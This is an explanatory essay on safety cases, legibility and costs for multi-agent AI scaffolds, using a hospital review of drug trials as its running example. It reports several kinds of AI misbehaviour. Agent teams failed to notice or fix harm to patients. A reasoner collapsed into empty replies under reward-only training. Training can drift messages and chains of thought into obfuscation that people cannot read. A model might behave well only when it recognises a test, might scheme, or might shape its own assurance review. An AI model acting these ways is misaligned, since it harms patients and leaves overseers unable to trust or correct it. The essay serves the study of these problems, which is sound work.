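The suspected cause was diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each leave an emergency to someone else. Another model read the record of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents tended to keep to their own part even when they saw harm that they would have corrected if working alone. This restraint is partly good, since an agent that freely rewrites other people's work can also do damage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real cyberattack in 2026 in which an agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

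Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much diffusion of responsibility explained by comparing scores before and after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing. On the sepsis task, the adjustment cut the single agent's lead over the team from 24.1 points to 3.9 across the five models, so these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the lead. On the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a well-supported explanation of the sepsis result but not a general law.

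Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Other changes did better on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Extra cases caught, in points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| A safety document that the manager writes before dividing the work | 15.2 | 6% |
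| A safety lead: one programmer with responsibility for the whole and authority to change any file | 26.4 | 76% |
| Both the document and the lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each programmer more cautious about their own part. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender, although Opus 4.6's teams still scored 8 points below the single agent.

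The hospital's scaffold restricts its calls more than these teams restricted their agents. A programmer agent could have tested the whole program but didn't, whereas call 54 never receives the final answer and so couldn't object to it. The committee could add a call 101 as safety lead and give it the draft answer, the twelve records and the power to send any record back. But it would also need the twelve reports to notice what the records left out, and that would put most of the reasoning back inside one call. The pharmacist could take the role instead if she has the time, though the experiments tested only AI leads.

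Coordination is harder still when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, in 77 scenarios about shared budgets, calendars, bookings and software releases. Teams did worse in all four settings. When agents shared a computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for the coordinator.

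In the group bookings, one user made a special request, and teams honoured it about half as often as the coordinator did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that confirmed the booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent confirmed before the message entered its context. When code blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were repeated without this block. The hospital's calls all serve one committee, so they have no competing users, but a similar rule could stop call 100 from running until its input includes every doubt from earlier calls.

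### Training the whole scaffold on its results

The models in these experiments had finished training before anyone put them in a team, but a developer can also train the team itself. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agents complete a task together and receive one reward for success or failure. Sometimes the same model weights are used for every role.

Suppose the hospital did this, and rewarded all hundred calls whenever the recommended dose matched an expert panel's. The reward would not depend on whether "moderate" kept its ordinary meaning. The score might even rise if call 54 began returning "moderate" for trials that favour 10 mg and call 99 began treating the word as support for 10 mg. The pharmacist would still read the word as a statement about bias.

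The most direct evidence comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied ReMA, a system in which a planner sets the steps and a reasoner carries them out. One model plays both roles, and training rewards only the final answer. After training, the reasoner often returned a blank response, or copied or summarised the planner's message, and the planner did almost all the reasoning.

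The researchers measured each message's influence by blocking the model's access to it and recording how much the probabilities for the next message changed. Both roles had substantial influence before training, but the reasoner had much less afterwards. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, so the score barely reflected the collapse in the division of labour.

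They traced part of the problem to a detail of the training method, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns in a solution. If *Z* is the raw signal from a turn and *T* the number of turns, the turn's effect on the model is

*g* = *Z* / *T*

When a two-turn solution and a four-turn solution earn the same reward and have equal raw signals, each turn of the shorter one counts twice as much. The model therefore learns to prefer fewer exchanges, and a reasoner that contributes nothing keeps the exchange short. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and neither did an instruction to avoid trivial replies. ReMA's records would still show a planner and a reasoner, but those labels would not reliably indicate where the reasoning happened.

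Training can change the language too. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents started with human language and drifted away from it when trained on a reward unrelated to language, though their messages stayed useful to each other. Something similar happens within single calls. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer, though Claude models were more legible. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training a model to produce safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, even if nobody grades the reasoning.

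None of these studies measured how well people could follow a scaffold of many calls before and after such training, so the evidence that the training would spoil the hospital's records is indirect, though consistent.

Developers who care mainly about scores have only modest reasons to avoid training agents on final success alone. In one planning task in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a team trained this way reached 89 per cent accuracy, against 93 per cent when training also rewarded intermediate progress. Some designs also remove the text that agents exchange. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents exchange internal numbers instead of words, with a reported gain of 14.6 per cent and no extra training. A scaffold built that way would have no readable intermediate results.

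One way to limit the damage is to train only part of the system. For Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot trained the model that hands out the work and froze the subagents that do it, so the subagents' use of language could not drift during that stage. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives different reasons for the choice: training everything together is unstable, and a correct final answer "does not guarantee flawless subagent execution".

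Another way is to reward the messages themselves. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives each agent part of a table of ratings and scores both the messages the agents send each other and the answers they give privately. The training program can score both because it has the whole table. The hospital could do the same for group sizes, but for bias ratings it would need the pharmacist to make a table of correct ones.

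### Different models in separate roles

Another remedy, from Drexler's open agency model, is to have different models propose, criticise and monitor, so that no single model's habits affect the whole system. There is some evidence that sameness does harm. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model were given the same traffic warning and kept avoiding the emptier road, which left the whole group worse off. People's habits varied more. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The paper attributes the harm to the combination of identical models and shared information, though it did not test the effect of varied habits separately.

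But variety doesn't always require different models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to make at least six requests for one resource and two for another to complete eight jobs. When researchers put a different random number in each agent's prompt, the overall share of requests for each resource hardly changed, but choices within the groups became mixed enough for nine of 24 groups to finish every job. Random numbers are enough when the agents only need to avoid all doing the same thing. A second opinion on call 54 needs a different judgement, which even a model from another company may not provide, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

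Using different models also wouldn't obviously fix diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, a single agent checked the finished program more often than a team running the same model, so the division of work mattered as well as the model. Nine different models, each assigned one part, could leave the whole program unchecked for the same reason. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this, because every team ran on one Claude model. A second model also wouldn't have recovered the answer options that map-reduce dropped, unless its role included comparing the subtasks with the original question.

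Mixing models also makes testing harder. If the committee could choose among six models for each of four roles (extracting figures, rating bias, checking and combining), it would have 6⁴ = 1,296 possible systems. If it replaced the model in any one role, it would have to test complete reviews again.

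## What a safety case can claim from such a design

Because every change of model calls for new tests, a safety case has to name the exact model and scaffold it covers. Its top claim also has to state what the committee would accept. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general form for such a claim: as long as people use the system only for what it was meant to cover, it will do its job and create no unacceptable risks, from its first use to its last. A version for the hospital, with an invented figure, might be:

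*When this model and this scaffold review up to twelve trial reports, the answer misstates what the reports say about serious falls in at most 2 reviews out of 100.*

Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence such as test results supports the sub-claims. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) advocate making each step deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. They accept that this can require more evidence, but it means that anyone who thinks the top claim is false must be able to point to a false sub-claim. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the case a defeater, and reviewers deliberately search for defeaters.

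### Contracts between calls

Computer scientists have a method for arguing from the parts of a system to the whole, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract: if what it receives meets one condition, what it returns will meet another. In the usual notation, ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*B*⟩ means that part *M* guarantees *B* whenever *A* is true. When one part supplies another, the contracts link up:

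⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*B*⟩ and ⟨*B*⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*C*⟩ together give ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ then *M*₂ ⟨*C*⟩

Let *M*₁ be the twelve calls that extract the number of serious falls, such as call 53 for report 7, and let *M*₂ be call 99, which summarizes those numbers. *A* is the condition that each extracting call receives every page of its report that mentions falls, *B* is that the numbers are right, and *C* is that the summary is right. Someone who checks call 99 against its contract can ignore the reports and look only at how the call handles correct numbers. But if a report lists its falls only in an appendix that the scaffold doesn't pass on, *A* is false and the contracts give no guarantee about the answer.

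The argument can become circular if two parts each assume that the other works. The hospital avoids this because its calls run in a fixed order and no call provides input to an earlier one.

A programmer can prove that a short piece of ordinary code meets its contract. The function that converts 31 out of 212 to 14.6 per cent is a few lines long, and those lines determine its output for every pair of numbers. Nobody can prove the same about call 53, so the hospital has to run it on reports with known answers and count the mistakes. The contract is then weaker, and might say only that the number will be right at least 99 per cent of the time on reports like the tested ones.

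The allowance for error is easy to handle. If *M*₁ breaks its contract with probability at most *ε*₁ and *M*₂ with probability at most *ε*₂, the chain fails with probability at most *ε*₁ + *ε*₂, even if the failures tend to coincide. The condition "like the tested ones" is harder to handle, because no calculation can show that the next report resembles the earlier ones in every way that affects the model.

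### Parts that nobody can inspect

Engineers have long had to build safe systems from parts whose inner workings they don't know. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software (2006, amended 2015), has a category called software of unknown provenance. It covers ready-made software that wasn't developed for the device and older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers may use such software, but where its failure could injure someone, they must specify what the device needs it to do and check the supplier's published list of faults for any that could cause harm.

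The model in call 53 fits this category, but it has no comparable list. Engineers can usually reproduce a fault in a database, describe it and avoid whatever triggers it. A language model's faults are more like tendencies, such as misreading tables with a certain layout, and a small change to the prompt may trigger or hide them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the engineering of equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II also needs other known methods to establish the necessary properties, and no known set of methods can establish them for Class III. A large language model would be hard to place in Class I or II if safety depended on its judgement alone. The report also describes designs in which a conventional component supervises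 the AI, so that safety depends less on the AI. TR 5469 contains only guidance, and ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements.

In a later paper, *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby raise more basic doubts. Engineers normally need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure in the usual way. But they acknowledge that a guard often needs machine learning itself, for instance to recognise other vehicles on a road. The hospital has both kinds of guard. The code that fixes the order of calls is simple enough to assure, but call 55 uses the same opaque model as the calls it checks.

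A supplier can make a manufacturer's job easier by providing a safety argument for the manufacturer to build on. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes such modular cases. Railway suppliers, for example, state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, and whoever installs the part has to meet them.

Barrett and colleagues tested whether a customer could use an AI developer's safety case in this way. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people and which wants an AI coding agent to write its product software. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that the underlying model, Gemini 2.5, was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. RobotCorp couldn't rely on this case. It depended on Google's internal oversight,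 which RobotCorp wouldn't have. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, were also unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues report that leading AI developers don't offer component cases for customers to build on. They recommend that developers supply one with each model, stating the model's conditions of use and known failure modes. The known failure modes would give the hospital something closer to the fault list that IEC 62304 calls for. Without them, the hospital has to find the model's faults itself.

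### A fragment of the hospital's case

Here is part of an argument for the top claim about falls, with invented evidence. "Call 53" and "call 55" stand for the corresponding calls on all twelve reports.

| Claim | Support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scaffold asks every question that a correct statement about falls depends on, and gives each call the pages it needs. | Reading the scaffold | A statistician and a pharmacist have reviewed the list of calls. |
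| 2. The one-page records copy the extracted numbers exactly, and call 100 cannot start until the pharmacist has settled every number that call 55 queries. | Code-enforced limits | A programmer has checked the code. |
| 3. Call 53 returns a wrong number of falls for at most 1 report in 100. | Statistics | It made no errors on 299 reports with known answers. |
| 4. Call 55 queries at least 9 in 10 of those wrong numbers. | Statistics, and trust in the model | It queried all 29 errors that the pharmacist planted. |
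| 5. Given correct records, calls 97, 99 and 100 misstate the falls in at most 1 review in 200. | Statistics | They made no errors on 598 sets of records. |
| 6. The model treats real reviews as it treated the tests. | Trust in the model | Nothing observed so far contradicts it. |

A wrong number gets through if call 53 makes a mistake and call 55 misses it. By claims 3 and 4, this happens for at most 1 report in 1,000. Across twelve reports, and with the allowance for the later calls,

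P(the answer misstates the falls) ≤ 12 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.017

The limit of 1.7 per cent is just inside the 2 per cent that the committee would accept. Each statistical claim is given the fewest tests that provide 95 per cent confidence when there are no errors. Because each set of tests has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, confidence in all three claims together could be as low as 85 per cent. The committee should see this 85 per cent figure alongside the 1.7 per cent limit.

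Claim 1 needs no statistics, but it depends on which problems the reviewers think of. For example, no call checks whether the patients who left trial 7 early were the frailest. This gap would defeat a top claim that 5 mg causes fewer falls, but it doesn't defeat the claim in the fragment, which covers only what is in the reports. Barrett and colleagues warn about this kind of repair and tell reviewers to check whether a case has become coherent only because someone narrowed the system's boundary. The narrower claim is legitimate if the committee knows that the case doesn't establish what caused the difference. If a member reads the claim as "the lower dose is safer", the case has misled her, even though every sentence in it is true.

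### Where a biased model breaks the argument

Suppose the model always counts a fall as serious only if it breaks a bone, while some trials also count falls that put the patient in hospital. Most reports give the total in a table, and call 53 copies it correctly. In about 1 report in 100, the model has to add up the serious falls from a written description, and it leaves out those that broke no bone. Call 55 then checks the total against the same description, uses the same definition and accepts the wrong number.

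Claim 4 fails first. Call 55 misses all of these errors instead of 1 in 10, and the limit rises to

12 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.125

The case now allows for a wrong answer in one review out of eight, so the top claim no longer follows. Yet the other five claims can still be true. Even claim 6 holds, since the model behaves exactly as it did in the tests.

The hospital's evidence for claim 4 looked sound because the pharmacist had invented the errors she used to test call 55. Call 53 had made no mistakes in testing, so she had no real ones to use. She swapped numbers and changed digits, which the model detects easily, but it classifies its own misreading as correct. RobotCorp's case had a similar weakness. One step relied on four properties being jointly sufficient, which requires that nothing can defeat all four together. The team left the possibility that something could as an open defeater and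 rated its severity as high.

The committee could repair the argument by leaving out call 55, the checker. The limit would be 1.7 per cent again if tests showed that call 53 was wrong for at most 1 report in 1,000. Showing this would require call 53 to make no errors on about 3,000 reports with known answers, ten times as many as before. Using a different model as the checker might require fewer reports, but the hospital would have to test it on real mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

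Other biases would defeat other claims. If the model misread one report in ten, the 299 tests would almost certainly expose it, and claim 3 would fail before anyone used the system. If the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, claim 6 would fail, and claims 3, 4 and 5 would all lose their support even though their test results had not changed. Barrett and colleagues list the same defeater for Google DeepMind's case. They rate it as severe for the argument that the model is incapable of harm and as inapplicable to the arguments that rely on controls. It doesn't apply to claim 2 in the hospital's case either, because the code runs the same way whether or not the model recognises a test.

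### What the records are good for

Claim 6 is also the claim that readable records can't establish, because it concerns the next review and the records cover only past ones.

Records are much more useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose a researcher tells the hospital that last year's answer gave too few falls for trial 7. An investigator can follow the citation in the final answer to the one-page record, and from there to call 53, where she finds the number 6 beside a description of nine falls. She can then search other reviews for similar descriptions and rerun those calls. If the hospital had put all twelve reports into one call, she would know that the answer was wrong but would have no intermediate result to compare with its source. She would not know why the model left out three falls in either case, but with the records she can change the instruction for call 53 and rerun it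 on the same page to see whether the number changes.

People who build such systems want records for much the same reasons. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 early adopters at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating models. Some wanted developers to be able to see the inner workings to find bugs. Another wanted audit logs that follow the agents' communication step by step. One pointed out that companies launching a product describe what it can do and very rarely what it can't. The interviews are good evidence of what builders want from records, but not of how often they get it. Naik and colleagues also note that tracing how agents influence one another is among the hardest problems in these systems.

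OpenAI plans to use records in a similar way while it trains models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

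*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the rest of the guidelines, which OpenAI is putting into practice internally. The company would keep unalterable records of what its agents do, so that investigators can trace incidents. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety argument would write a dissenting report, and each of the senior leaders reviewing the argument could veto the training run. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI would publish the findings.

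Most of these measures deal with what happens when a model misbehaves or an argument turns out to be wrong. That emphasis is reasonable, since OpenAI can't prove its models will behave. Unlike the hospital, OpenAI can inspect its models' training and internal activity, yet it still treats a complete safety case as a future goal. The hospital should therefore be modest about claim 6. It has stronger grounds for its claims about consequences, which are that no call can change a prescription and that a wrong number leaves a record.

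### When nobody can follow the file

Both the investigator and the person who relies on the safety case need to understand the records. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, proposes two documents for this purpose. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. The people involved set out what they themselves understand in a Personal Understanding Statement, so that others can challenge it.

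Barrett and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The decision-maker marks each part of the case either as something she could reconstruct and defend herself or as "warranted deference". The second label means that she knows what the part is for and can justify trusting the people who understand it. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't grasp, with a note on whether her decision depends on it. The chair of the hospital's committee might write:

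| Item | Does she grasp it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model finds the number of falls on a page | Not at all | No, only on how often the number is right | Records the gap and moves on |
| How the code holds back call 100 | Its role only | Yes | Defers to the programmer and states why she trusts the check |
| Whether call 55 notices the model's own mistakes | Partly | Yes | Asks for a test on real mistakes, or removes claim 4 |

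The procedure also makes people list their idealisations and ask whether each is true enough for the decision. The hospital's calculation treats every wrong number that gets through as a misstated answer. This is false, because one wrong number among twelve may change nothing, but it errs on the safe side and keeps the calculation simple. Assuming that calls 53 and 55 make unrelated mistakes would also simplify the calculation, but it would hide any link between the two calls' mistakes, which is the fault that matters.

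In their trial, a team of four worked on the RobotCorp scenario for twelve weeks. They began with a decision to deploy the coding agent and ended with a less critical one, whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit to gaps in a case they had worked on. But nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed, so the trial doesn't show that these would expose a decision-maker who only sounds well informed. The method's developer also supported the team, and the trial didn't compare it with a team that worked without the method.

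The file's length is the simpler obstacle. At three minutes each, a hundred thousand outputs would take the pharmacist 5,000 hours to read. If she reads 299 at random, which takes about 15 hours, and finds no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong, however long the file is. Nearly a thousand of the hundred thousand could still be wrong. The committee might ask a model to read everything and summarise it, but the safety case would need versions of claims 4 and 6 for the summary.

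Barrett and colleagues warn that a capable system that takes part in its own assurance could make the case too complicated for the decision-maker to understand, or shape the review in its favour. Their remedies include making people defend the case without automated help and giving them a plausible but flawed argument from a model to see whether they find the flaw. Both remedies test the people involved rather than the case file, and neither takes 5,000 hours.

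Unfamiliar ideas are a harder problem. Suppose a stronger model in call 97 groups the trials by a property it calls "recovery reserve", and no statistician on the committee recognises the concept. The record is no longer legible, because the committee can read the words but can't understand the grouping, and sampling more of the record doesn't help. Deference isn't warranted either, because no person understands the idea well enough to vouch for it. The only other responses in the register are to close the gap or withhold the decision. The committee could try to close the gap by asking for a definition in terms of age, weight and kidney function, then having a statistician regroup the trials by hand. It could also rewrite the code to accept only groupings from an approved list, but it would then lose any benefit of the new grouping.

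Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing we can't understand a very advanced AI may itself be useful. Here the chair would learn from it which claims she can still use. Claim 5 doesn't cover "recovery reserve", because no such grouping appeared in the 598 tests. Claim 2 still holds, and so does the rule that no call can change a prescription, because neither depends on anyone understanding the model's reasons.

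## What the design costs in capability, money and time

If the committee forbids groupings like "recovery reserve", it also gives up any better answers they would have produced. That loss is part of the scaffold's cost in capability, which is the gap between its results and those of the best end-to-end system with the same computing budget. An end-to-end system runs as one piece from input to result, with no required readable stages. The scaffold also has a cost in resources: the extra computing, delay and engineering it needs to match the end-to-end system's results. If score(*X*, *B*) is the result that design *X* achieves with budget *B*, then

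capability cost = score(best end-to-end, *B*) − score(scaffold, *B*)

resource cost = *B*(scaffold) / *B*(best end-to-end), for the same score

Scaffolds can reduce capability, as when Radhakrishnan and colleagues lost accuracy by isolating subquestions and CaMeL failed to finish some tasks. They can also use a lot of resources, as MAKER did with its three million calls. But a scaffold can also improve capability or save resources.

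Suppose each of the hospital's trial reports is 12,000 tokens long. A single call that reads all twelve processes 144,000 tokens. In the scaffold, six of the eight calls on each report read pages from it. If each of those calls receives half the report, they process 432,000 tokens across the twelve reports, three times as many. The delay grows much less, because most calls run in parallel. The longest chain has six calls, so at 30 seconds each the scaffold finishes in three minutes. The pharmacist's hour of checking probably costs more than all the tokens.

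Splitting the task can save money on testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a single call misstates the falls in at most 2 reviews out of 100, the hospital would need 149 test reviews without a mistake, since 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. At twelve reports per review, it would need 1,788 reports with known answers. The hospital's safety case used only 299 such reports, plus 598 sets of records, though it gave less confidence overall. If the hospital can't trust call 55 as a checker, it needs about 3,000 reports, and testing the parts then takes more work than testing the whole.

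### Giving both designs the same budget

Scaffolds often look better than they are because they use more computing than the single call they are compared with. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent designs under the same limit on reasoning tokens, using questions that required several linked facts. The single agent reasoned and answered in one call. In the sequential pipeline, a planner divided the question into steps, separate calls worked through them and passed written messages forward, and a last call combined the results. In a third design, two agents answered and criticised each other, and another call made the decision. The scores below are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

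| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential pipeline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

When both designs have a limit of 10,000 tokens, the pipeline scores 3.9 points lower than the single agent. The pipeline's best average, 38.9 per cent, took a limit of 2,000 tokens. The single agent did as well with 500, so the pipeline needed about four times the token limit for the same result. The pipeline with 10,000 tokens scores almost ten points higher than the single agent with 100, but that gap comes from the unequal limits and doesn't show that splitting the task helps. The 100-token limit is a special case because it is too low for useful reasoning in either design.

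Tran and Kiela explain the gap with the same inequality that limits what call 99 can learn from a summary. An agent with the full context *C* could always write the pipeline's messages *M* for itself and then answer from them as the pipeline does. Its lowest achievable error rate can therefore be no higher:

*P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*)

This assumes that the agent makes full use of its context, which real models don't. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 per cent the pipeline was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. A hospital might therefore gain accuracy by splitting the task if its reports are badly scanned, but probably not if they are clean.

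The single agent and the pipeline also made different mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of the harder questions, and only the pipeline was right on 72. The pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent had missed. It also strayed from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases, it found the right answer in its reasoning but didn't return it.

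These results are good evidence against crediting a scaffold with gains that come from extra tokens, but they don't show how much performance readability loses in general. Debate nearly caught up at the highest limit, so much of the loss comes from one way of splitting the work. The models are now old and had no tools. The limit also counted only reasoning tokens, so it left out the input tokens used when several calls read the same pages.

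### Teams of agents on six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the comparison with agents that use tools. They tested 260 combinations of a model, a task set and one of five arrangements, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget for each arrangement:

- A *single agent* does everything.
- *Independent* agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
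- In a *centralised* team, one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with each other.
- A *hybrid* team has a central agent and also lets the others talk among themselves.

The percentages in brackets show the change relative to the single agent.

| Task set | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
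| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

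The average change across all the teams was −0.3 per cent, which describes none of them well. The run records explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. The central agent then combined their findings, which a single agent had no time to collect. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split these steps among three agents, but only the crafting agent was necessary, and the messages used up budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

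Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to all 260 results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* measures how well a single agent does on the task, in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45 per cent, and beyond that point more agents should make the result worse. The equation picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back from the fit.

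The 45 per cent threshold is less secure than that success suggests. The first number, 0.040, could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155, a range that would shift the threshold considerably. The second was only suggestive after a correction for testing 19 effects at once, and it lost significance when the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same task set. The researchers call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient that survived both checks shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. The table also includes exceptions, such as the gains by decentralised teams on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9 per cent. Single-agent scores were almost the same for financial analysis and command-line work, but central coordination greatly improved results on one and worsened them on the other.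 Whether a task can be divided into separate parts seems to be a better guide to whether coordination will help than how hard the task is.

Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused during a run, not the increase in wrong answers. On average, independent teams succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time, centralised teams 46.3 per cent and single agents 46.6 per cent. Independent teams therefore failed 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 times as often as single agents, while centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Central checking helped, especially with forgetting (agents forgot facts in 8.3 per cent of centralised runs and 24.1 per cent of independent ones), but it mostly corrected problems that dividing the work had caused.

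Checking also took time. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team uses 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Those multiples equal the ratios of the teams' turns to the single agent's, so they are only a rough guide to what the tokens would cost.

The researchers built these teams to perform well and did not examine whether a person could follow them, so the study measures the cost of dividing the labour, not of making the scaffold readable. A readable scaffold could cost more, because it may forbid free discussion and force results into fixed fields. It could also cost less, because the hospital's hundred calls involve no negotiation over who does what. For the hospital, the financial result is encouraging for extracting figures from twelve reports, but the Minecraft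 result is a reason for caution on the question of frail patients.

### Fixed workflows and free agents in programming

Programming offers a longer record, because researchers have compared both designs on the same tests for more than two years. In SWE-bench, a system receives a software project and a description of a fault, and must write a change, called a patch, that passes hidden tests. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether a model needed to choose its own actions to do this. Their workflow had three fixed phases:

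1. *Localisation* narrows the search from the project's list of files to a few suspicious ones, then to functions, then to the lines that need editing.
2. *Repair* produces several candidate patches for those lines.
3. *Validation* writes tests that reproduce the fault, runs them together with the project's existing tests, and picks the best patch.

Agentless fixed 96 of 300 faults (32 per cent) for an average of $0.70 each. No open-source agent did better at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that agents struggled to choose among too many possible actions, and that a person could hardly find the wrong decision in a run of 30 or 40 turns. At that point readability seemed to involve no trade-off. OpenAI also found that Agentless was the best open-source scaffold for GPT-4o, which solved 33.2 per cent of the 500 human-checked problems in SWE-bench Verified.

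The advantage of fixed workflows shrank as models improved. Anthropic gave an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet two general tools, let it decide each step for itself, and reported that it solved 49 per cent of the same 500 problems. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same model at 50.8 per cent with an Agentless workflow. The difference is about nine problems, and the compute budgets didn't match. The workflow produced 40 patches and 40 tests for each problem, while many of the agent's successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

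Yang and colleagues' own model allows a closer comparison. In a fixed workflow with one patch and one test, it solved 48.0 per cent of tasks. After further training on 5,000 records of agents at work, it solved 48.6 per cent in one attempt as an agent that chose its own steps. With 40 patches and 40 tests, the workflow reached 60.4 per cent, the best result for a workflow at that time, so most of its lead over the agent came from repeated attempts.

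But Yang and colleagues treated the workflow as a step towards an agent. They used it to teach the model to find faults, edit code and check its work, and then moved those skills into the agent. Their reason was that a fixed sequence works badly when a repair needs several rounds of changes. They also point out that errors in a workflow are hard to monitor, because they appear only in the long reasoning inside a single call. Three readable phases therefore don't help much if the decisive mistake is in the long reasoning within one of them.

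By 2026, letting a model choose its actions had become the normal way to test it. SWE-bench compares models in a plain loop with "no special scaffold structure". *CrossSWE* (2026), a test of changes that span several projects, runs five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the same kind of loop, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per attempt. Some designs are still fixed, such as *TDFlow* (2025), which doesn't let the model choose what to do next, and *AgentForge* (2026), which requires a plan, a patch, tests, repairs and a review, each from one of five roles.

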